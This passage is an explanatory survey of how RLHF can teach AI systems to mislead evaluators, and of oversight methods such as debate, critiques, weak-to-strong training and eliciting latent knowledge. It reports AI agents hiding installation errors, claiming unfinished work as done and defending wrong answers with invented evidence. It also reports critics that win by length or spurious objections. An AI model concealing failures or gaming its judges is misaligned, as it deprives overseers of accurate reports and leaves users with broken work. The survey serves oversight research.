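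$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

A policy can therefore raise its believed return by doing better work, making people overrate it more, or making people underrate it less.

A policy shows **deceptive inflation** when its overestimation error and its believed return are both higher than those of some reference policy. Lang and colleagues take deception to mean systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which a policy can do without intending to deceive.

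**Overjustification** occurs when a policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. The policy gives up too much return to give people a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. Reporting on last week's work would take only fifteen minutes, but the student spends the whole hour on it. The adviser is better informed, but the project suffers because they never discuss what to do next.

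In the opening example, the silent agent, which omits its failures, has an overestimation error of 0.54, because it fails 60% of the time and evaluators credit each failure with 0.9. The candid agent, which reports its failures, has an overestimation error of zero. Training that moves from the candid agent to the silent one produces deceptive inflation. It also fits the formal definition of overjustification, but only because evaluators underrate every success by 0.1 and the silent agent has fewer successes to underrate. The definition therefore covers some policies that make no effort to justify their behavior to evaluators.

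Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 assumes that observations are deterministic. It proves that if a policy is optimal under this kind of training but not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with any truly optimal policy that the training would not have chosen.

This follows from the identity above. The trained policy has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the truly optimal policy, so its gap $J_{\text{obs}}-J$ is larger. The gap equals $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$, so the trained policy must have either a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. If its overestimation error is higher, the policy misleads people more and looks better to them, which is deceptive inflation. If its underestimation error is lower, the policy informs people better but performs worse, which is overjustification.

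The theorem does not quantify either effect, and it compares fully optimal policies, which real training never quite reaches. The errors alone are also poor evidence of a bad policy. Lang and colleagues give a case in which training finds a truly optimal policy that evaluators still overrate.

### An installation log

In one of their worked examples, an agent installs software on a user's computer. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the chip. Success earns 10 more points, and failure loses 5. The agent can also set the installation command to discard error messages. A hidden failure loses 6 points, because people dislike it slightly more than an open one.

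The evaluator sees only the log. If CUDA installs correctly, the success appears in the log whether or not the agent hides errors. If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped after installing them, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and hidden the error.

Suppose the installation works half the time and the evaluator thinks a bare log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth $1-6=-5$, so the evaluator values a bare log at $-2$. An attempt with hidden errors produces a visible success worth 11 half the time and a bare log the other half. The evaluator therefore values this attempt at $(11-2)/2=4.5$, but its true value is $(11-5)/2=3$. The table repeats the calculation for every option and adds a case where the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a bare log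 hides a failure.

| After the drivers, the agent | True value, 50% chance | Believed value, 50% chance | True value, 10% chance | Believed value, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, the best behaviour is to try it and log any errors. Training instead produces an agent that hides them, because hiding them has the highest believed value. This is deceptive inflation, with an overestimation error of 1.5. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent it. The agent hides errors whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$, where $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. Here $r$ is 1, so the threshold is about 83%. If people minded a hidden failure no more than an open one, $r$ would be zero and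 the agent would hide errors at any suspicion below 100%.

But suspicion can also cause a problem called overjustification. When the installation rarely works, the agent should stop after the drivers. A suspicious evaluator, however, takes the resulting bare log as a probable cover-up and values it at $-4.4$. Training therefore favors attempting an installation that will almost certainly fail, with errors logged, because the log then shows that nothing was hidden.

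In this second case, the agent behaves wrongly however suspicious the evaluators are. They always rate an agent that hides errors above one that stops, because a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping and the occasional success looks excellent. The agent therefore hides failures if the evaluators are trusting, and makes a pointless attempt in full view if they are suspicious.

Lang and colleagues' other main example has the same property. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log shows no message when the NumPy installation succeeds, but the agent can add an option that prints a long confirmation, which the user doesn't want to read. If evaluators tend to assume that no message means success, training teaches the agent to skip NumPy. Otherwise, it teaches the agent to print the confirmation. If the installation has a 50% chance of success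 and the unwanted text carries a penalty of 1, the agent's behavior switches when evaluators put the chance that no message means success at 30%. The quiet installation that people want never gets the highest average rating, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log without risking a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues also ran the examples as simulations, with a computed evaluator making the choices. The learned policies switched behaviour where the algebra predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy case. The simulations do not measure how strongly real people hold such beliefs.

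### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

When training attaches people's feedback to the wrong event, one repair is to attach it to the event they thought they were judging. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that this approval contains useful information. An algorithm with access to the evaluator's belief that the hand had grasped the ball could infer that grasping is good and reward it.

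Lang and colleagues had already tried this on their installation examples. They gave the algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs and had it look for a reward that would explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs. They tested four settings in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, and the corrected version chose the right behaviour in three of them. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting did not fully determine the reward.

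The CUDA example shows how feedback can leave the reward undetermined even when the algorithm knows exactly what people believe. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so evaluators never score the two kinds of success separately. The algorithm can infer from their choices only the average of the two rewards, weighted by how likely they think each kind of success is. Suppose they consider the two equally likely. Success is really worth 10 points either way, but a reward of 30 for success with errors suppressed and $-10$ for success with errors logged would lead to the same choices. More comparisons of the same kind would never rule out this second reward function, and an algorithm that learned it would train the agent to suppress errors.

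In general, Lang and colleagues show that two candidate return functions are indistinguishable if their difference averages to a constant under every belief that an observation can produce. They call the remaining freedom the ambiguity, which is zero in the NumPy example. The evaluator in that example also confuses a quiet success with a skipped installation, but the other logs determine the value of every other step, and subtracting those values from the score for the silent log leaves only the value of the quiet success.

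### When the values can be recovered

It is unrealistic to write down a person's probabilities for every possible run of a complex system. Lang and Forré therefore describe people as thinking in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security hole. In notation like that of the medical assistant example, the true value of a run and the score that the evaluator gives an observation are

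$$G(s)=\sum_i w_i\,a_i(s), \qquad G_O(o)=\sum_i w_i\,\hat a_i(o),$$

where $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is really present and $\hat a_i$ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. The weights $w_i$ are the same in both sums, because the evaluator is wrong about the facts and not about what they value. Lang and Forré call the list of features, together with $a_i$, $\hat a_i$ and any known restrictions on the weights, a human belief model.

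If the belief model is known, each score is a linear equation in the unknown weights. With enough varied observations, the algorithm can solve for the weights and apply them to the true features. Lang and Forré prove that the return function can be recovered if the true feature list of every possible run can be written as a weighted combination of feature lists that evaluators believed they saw. If nothing else is known about the weights, this condition is also necessary.

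They illustrate it with people who score code on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluators see four pieces of code and miss a vulnerability in one of them. Because they believe none of the four has a vulnerability, the weight for that feature is multiplied by zero in every equation. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities therefore fits their scores as well as the correct one does.

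Suppose they also score a fifth piece of code, which has the same features as the one they misjudged, but this time they notice the vulnerability. They give it $-7$, having given the other one 3 (these scores are invented). The believed feature lists differ only in the vulnerability, so its weight must be $-10$. The algorithm can now correct the misjudged code's score to $3-10=-7$.

So evaluators can make mistakes, as long as they recognise each thing they care about in at least some of the cases they see. When they don't, outside knowledge can sometimes fill the gap. For example, if designers know that people would value two situations equally because one is a mirror image of the other, feedback on either one determines the value of both. But if evaluators never recognise a feature and nothing else is known about its weight, the measurement error has the same effect as leaving the feature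 out of the reward.

The correction also requires a way to detect vulnerabilities that the evaluator can't, because the algorithm can apply the value of $-10$ only if it can identify which programs contain them.

### Why the evaluator's features are unknown

Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features a person uses to judge a reply. In the medical example, a clinician may mark a reply down because its tone would frighten the patient, without being able to name everything that gave that impression. The mathematics assumes that both the list and the strength of the evaluator's belief that each feature is present are known. RLHF collects neither, and the same preference between two answers could come from different values or different beliefs.

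The proposed workaround is to replace the true belief model with a broader one that "covers" it, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the true model allows. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the broader model, that model recovers the correct values without anyone needing to know the evaluator's own features. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may need more varied feedback or stronger assumptions.

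They propose building such a model by using the internal activity of a large AI model as the features. Researchers have found that many concepts people recognise correspond to linear combinations of a language model's internal signals. If this holds for everything the evaluator cares about, the AI model's features include the evaluator's, even though no one has listed them.

The algorithm also needs a second version of the AI model that represents each observation as the evaluator would, mistakes included. Lang and Forré suggest prompting or fine-tuning the model to think like a typical human evaluator, which they call the most speculative part of the proposal. The model might give the answers a mistaken person would give while its internal signals still represent the truth. Other researchers have found that internal signals can sometimes reveal whether a statement is true even when the model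 outputs a falsehood. This is useful for detecting lies, but it would be a problem here because the algorithm needs internal signals that match what the evaluator believed. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test any of this.

Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of people's beliefs leads to only a slightly wrong return function. But their bound on the error grows large when the observations barely separate one set of values from another, so a reward that can be recovered in principle may still be hard to recover in practice.

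Designers can also help evaluators see more of the outcome. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few fully informed judgements, which take more effort to collect, with many that take less, or letting evaluators question the system about what it did. Debate and other forms of AI assistance are also meant to give people a fuller view.

### Evidence from trained models

The clearest experimental evidence comes from a 2024 study of small models, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues), which measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. People working without time limits had prepared reliable answer keys for both tasks. The evaluators were 35 people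 hired online, who had three minutes per reading question, and 10 university students, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues ran the reading experiment with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they first watched how the students checked code. The students wrote about two simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

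| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. In one version of the reading task, people did worse than they would have by guessing between the two options. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

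This matches deceptive inflation, with the model before RLHF as the reference policy, because approval and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers both rose. Comparing the same model before and after training shows that training caused the change. The comparison can't show how large the effect is in current systems, because the models had about seven billion parameters, the evaluators were in a hurry, and the programming reward was designed to copy their weak checks.

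Evidence on recent models is closer to how people now use AI, but is less informative about training. Redwood Research's April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that on long and difficult tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left parts undone, claimed to have finished, and played down problems. This happened mostly on work that was hard to check with a program.

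One incident closely resembles the CUDA example. An agent was setting up new computers with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported only that the job was done. When the user later found that the machines didn't work and asked why, the agent turned out to have known about the failure. In another case, a user asked a model to combine several approaches to a problem and describe how they differed. One approach scored well because it was cheating. The model didn't clearly point this out, but acknowledged it immediately when asked.

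These cases suggest that asking the right question can often recover the missing information, which supports letting evaluators question the system. They don't show why the models left it out. Redwood Research expects the main cause to be reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks with poor grading, as the theory would predict, but the post does not test this. Some of the early stopping happened as the models neared the limit on how much text they could process at once, and some of the poor reporting may reflect limited ability.

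The post is based mainly on one researcher's experience with unusually difficult tasks and long periods of unsupervised work. It gives a roughly 70% chance that the behaviour will be much reduced within a year on similarly difficult tasks, but says similar problems will very likely persist where even experts disagree about what good work is.

Even an evaluation with automatic scoring can depend on how people classify a suspicious success. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. A training reward that counted cheating as success would reinforce the cheating along with the honest work. But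 a measurement taken after training can't show what the training rewarded or whether it taught the model to cheat.

Evaluators who know a task extremely well are much less likely to pass poor work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and further credit for experiments. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

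They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback throughout. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

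This shows that current agents can produce a complete research paper that experts on the question consider clearly inadequate. It doesn't show that training taught the agents to make weak work look finished, because agents that can't tell when a research question has been answered would produce similar papers. The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions themselves, an advantage that evaluators rarely have during training.

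## Methods that help people judge more, and where they stop

Few evaluators can spend months on a question, so researchers have proposed that AI systems help by looking for faults, explaining them, or reducing a large question to one small enough for a person to check. If these methods work, they make the scores in the reward more accurate. Whether they can also add an objective that the reward lacks is a separate question.

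### Recursive reward modeling and AI-written critiques

In recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people start with tasks they can judge unaided, and developers use their judgements to train a system, as in ordinary RLHF. That system then helps people judge harder tasks, and developers use the assisted judgements to train the next system. To train a system that designs computer chips, for example, developers would first train helpers that simulate a chip's performance, calculate the heat it gives off and look for security holes. An engineer would then use the helpers' findings to score the design.

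For the medical assistant, one helper might find the side effects in the drug's leaflet while another lists other causes of swollen ankles. A rater reads the reply with these findings and gives a score that trains the reward model. The method assumes that each helper's job is easier to judge than the job it helps with, and that errors don't build up. A helper trained on slightly wrong judgements gives slightly wrong help, which affects the judgements that train the next system. The 2018 paper set out this plan without testing it.

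In a simpler form of help, a model critiques an answer, and a person reads the question, the answer and the critique before rating the answer. This works only if the person can tell real faults from invented ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether critiques will keep up with answers as models improve.

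### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and challenge each other's claims, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The verdict determines the reward, with the winner gaining what the loser loses. Debate assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If so, training rewards honest arguments.

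Suppose the man with swollen ankles has started taking amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, and the assistant replies that amlodipine cannot be the cause. A rater without medical training might believe this. In a debate over the reply, the opposing system points out that the drug's leaflet lists ankle swelling as a side effect. The assistant answers that this applies only to high doses. The opponent quotes the line, which includes no such limit. The rater reads that one line and marks the reply as wrong.

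The rater didn't need to know any pharmacology, because the debaters had narrowed the dispute to something anyone could check. Debate saves the judge more work as the question gets larger. If a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for four levels, there are 10,000 claims at the bottom. The opponent picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge checks only one of the 10,000. This works only if the opponent knows where the weak claim is.

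### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can exploit this requirement by breaking an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. The dishonest debater then divides whichever range the honest debater challenges in the same way. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in earlier debate experiments.

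Prover-estimator debate changes what the honest side has to do. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then chooses one claim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In simplified form, the prover's reward for that round is

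$$c\,s\,(z-\hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability and $z$ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if the prover called the probability too low, $-1$ if too high, and 0 if about right. The factor $c$ grows from round to round. In the last round a human judgement supplies $z$. Before that, $z$ comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the claims one level down, so the prover can also profit from inconsistencies between the estimator's answers. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

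Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and the prover says this is too low. With $c$ set to 1, the prover gains 0.3 if the claim is true and loses 0.7 if it is false, which averages to zero when the true chance is 70%. The prover can therefore profit on average only by finding a claim whose estimate is wrong and telling whether it is too high or too low.

This defeats the argument about primes. Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither side can tell which. The estimator assigns each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, but assigns no chance to all ten being free of factors. Whichever range the prover picks is probably free of factors, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover divides that range into ten and repeats the process, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover also receives an opening reward for agreeing with the estimator's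 first estimate of the main question. The estimator can immediately rate the number as probably not prime, so a false answer earns little there either.

The paper proves a guarantee for each side. For any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator needing only moderately more computation that, on average, keeps the reward for wrong answers close to zero. A prover who answers correctly can secure a positive reward against any estimator, but only if the argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

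$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some modest number $\rho$. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be flawed, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study can therefore be enough to make the conclusion fail with certainty, which gives $\rho=4$. A proof with 100 necessary steps has $\rho=100$, since a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee that one of them fails.

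The protocol may reject a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable version of it. This is deliberate, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false when the argument is unstable. Stability also reduces the amount of training needed. With three levels of ten claims each, an opponent who guesses where the flaw lies in an ordinary recursive debate would find it about once in 1,000 debates. With $\rho=4$, a useful signal appears after about 64 debates.

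These results are theoretical, and a July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. They also assume that people judge the last, smallest claim correctly and that training brings both systems close to their best strategies.

### Debates with human judges

The experiments closest to the medical example concern claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether such claims were true before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while advice from one AI system arguing for one side, which researchers call consultancy, lowered it by 1.3%.

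*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 507 human judges. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers also tried several AI models as judges, all weaker than the debaters. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the debate, with the AI judges working from their own beliefs.

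| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Several people voting, weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small model), debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Debate improved people's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but individual judges started below the 50% expected from chance and finished less than eight percentage points above it. Their verdicts are therefore a weak training signal, though combining several people's verdicts strengthens it. Using only confident verdicts would also help, since 75% of judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, but a developer would then discard nearly three quarters of the data.

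Consultancy is also a weak baseline in this design because the adviser had to defend the false statement half the time, which real assistants don't normally have to do. A harder comparison is open consultancy, in which the model chooses the answer it defends. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people using assistance methods did no better overall than people using open consultancy with an accurate model. It also notes that no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model had shown an advantage over open consultancy. People most need help when the adviser is often wrong, and debate may help them most in those cases.

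Debaters can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read and judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, the researchers kept the story's evidence the same but rewrote one side's speeches to use professional jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to facts that the judge had read first. Verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

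The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average debater's style may matter less. None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own. In training, both debaters could learn such techniques, and their effects might partly cancel out. But the verdicts would still depend partly on style, so training would reward style to that extent.

### AI judges and training

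Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic model helps a weak AI judge, the kind of judge that would give most of the verdicts in training. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, the critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

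The critic helped in three of five model pairings, adding 7 to 16 points to a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the mistake. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked answers themselves less often. One judge had verified the answer in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% of those reviewed with a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that before using a critic in training, developers could test whether it beats the judge working alone.

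The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of advisers, the cooperative format beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge and did slightly worse than debate for stronger judges.

These comparisons measure verdicts on answers from models that haven't trained against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and its verdict was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution.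 The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak is the more useful result because, when nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the best moment.

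In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit left less room to explain subtle faults. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless designers constrain them. They also report that a similar experiment by other researchers raised accuracy, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate can therefore reduce reward hacking by the solver while introducing it in the critic.

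### When the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight weakens as the overseen system becomes more capable relative to its overseer. They had many language models play four games against each other, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. The games were debate; Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent; a search for flaws planted in computer code; and a role-played contest between an AI system and its monitor.

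They gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, for its skill in each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A player rated 400 points below its opponent would therefore win one game in eleven. The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used as a measure of general ability. Greater general ability doesn't always improve performance in a particular game. On one set of debate questions, judges became more accurate as their general ability rose, while more able debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, ability made little difference to either side.

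Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well oversight would work in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. But shorter steps are each more likely to succeed, so the researchers looked for the best number of steps in each game.

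For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the role-played contest. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. The debate figure is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher figure does not show that it works better.

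These percentages are extrapolated from simple games in which models were prompted, but not trained, to defeat the overseer. The extrapolation also treats the steps as independent. The percentages are better evidence that methods respond differently to a growing gap than of how often oversight would succeed.

### Using what a stronger model has already learned

In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak supervisor labels examples, with some mistakes, and developers fine-tune a stronger model on those labels. If the stronger model already represents the intended distinction, such as the difference between correct and incorrect medical advice, it may learn to apply that distinction and ignore many of the mistakes. Developers could then use its judgements as a reward.

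Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2. They measured the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model on weak labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model on correct labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap. With an added training term that encouraged confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on standard language tasks. In predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, which is the job of a reward model, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

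The method works best when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to predict. If lay raters regularly approve confident but wrong medical answers, a capable model can learn to imitate their mistakes as easily as it can learn medicine, and imitating them fits the labels better.

Eliciting latent knowledge addresses outcomes that people can't see but the model may be able to infer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem in 2021 using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the video would look normal, but the system's internal predictions might still represent the theft. Developers would train a second component, called a reporter, to read those predictions and answer "Is the diamond still there?"

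People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, an honest reporter, which gives the system's own view, and a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe both answer correctly, so training scores them equally. They disagree when the video is misleading, which is when the answer matters. The method needs another reason to expect training to produce the honest reporter, and nobody has found one that works in general.

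In the medical assistant example, a model might predict from the wording of the man's message that he is likely to stop his treatment. An honest reporter could reveal that prediction, which raters could not learn from the reply. But the prediction could be wrong, and someone would still have to ask for it.

### An objective that nobody asked about

Suppose the assistant now gives the man a correct account of amlodipine, but in a tone so alarming that he stops taking all his tablets. The developers ask two debaters whether the account is correct. One quotes the leaflet, the other looks for an error and finds none, and the rater marks the reply as correct. The debate has reached the right answer, but the reply earns full reward despite its harmful tone because the developers asked only about accuracy.

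A debater who pointed out the frightening tone would gain nothing, because the tone is irrelevant to the question. Like better raters, debate reduces measurement error but doesn't add a missing objective to the reward. The same is true of a helper that checks side effects, a model trained on accuracy labels, or a reporter that answers a question about the leaflet.

One reply to this is to ask a broader question, such as "Is anything wrong with this answer?", which can bring in an objective that people forgot. A critic could object that the tone may scare the man into stopping his treatment and that the answer never tells him to speak to his doctor first. A rater who hadn't thought of this might agree and lower the score. If that happens often enough, the reward model will learn to penalise frightening replies, even though no one had listed the patient's later health as an objective.

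Whether this works depends on how well raters can tell sound objections from groundless ones. Suppose a critic objects to every reply, and raters accept 80% of sound objections and 30% of groundless ones (these numbers are invented). Faulty replies then lose more often than good ones, so training still favors good replies. If raters accept half of each kind, faulty and good replies lose equally often, and training does not discourage the fault. An objection about a line in the leaflet is like the first case because the rater can look it up. An objection that the man will probably stop his tablets is closer to the second, since nobody can check it while training runs. The reward then no longer omits that outcome, but measures it with error.

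When a question has no definite answer, a critic also has more ways to persuade the rater, because almost any reply could be shorter, fuller, warmer or more cautious. A critic rewarded for persuasion will raise whichever of these objections tends to succeed, and assistants may learn to write bland replies that attract fewer of them. Kenton and colleagues saw a critic dominate even when the question was whether a mathematical answer was right. The untrained critics that Elasky and colleagues studied are more encouraging, since they mostly erred by missing wrong answers and seldom invented objections, but their tasks had definite answers.

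Even an excellent critic that sees one reply at a time would miss faults that show only across thousands of replies, such as suggesting antibiotics slightly too readily. Developers could show it a large sample, but someone would first have to suspect that the overall pattern matters.

The debate and critique experiments described above each used a question fixed in advance (which statement was true, who was guilty, or whether an answer was correct), so they don't show how often open questions uncover missing objectives. Researchers could test this directly by giving critics some replies with a known fault on an objective that the critics' instructions don't mention, and some replies without the fault. They could then compare how often critics claim to find that fault in each group and how often raters accept the claim. Researchers would still have to decide whether finding missing objectives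 should be a job for oversight methods or for other research.

### Questions without clear criteria

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about it. One example is judging whether a reply will frighten a patient off his treatment. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. The difficult ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because adding raters with the same bias doesn't improve the score.

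Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that research whether the next AI model is safe. That work includes many fuzzy judgements, such as how much researchers can learn about a larger model from an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed one. They argue that training agents on human approval would concentrate the agents' remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Science usually corrects its mistakes through further experiments, but a mistaken judgement that a dangerous model is safe could cause serious harm before anyone could correct it.

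Breaking a fuzzy question into parts leaves some parts fuzzy, but it still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research. Recombining the parts is also difficult. If ten independent studies each double the odds that a model is safe, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one study, and a judge who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if each study is sound on its own terms.

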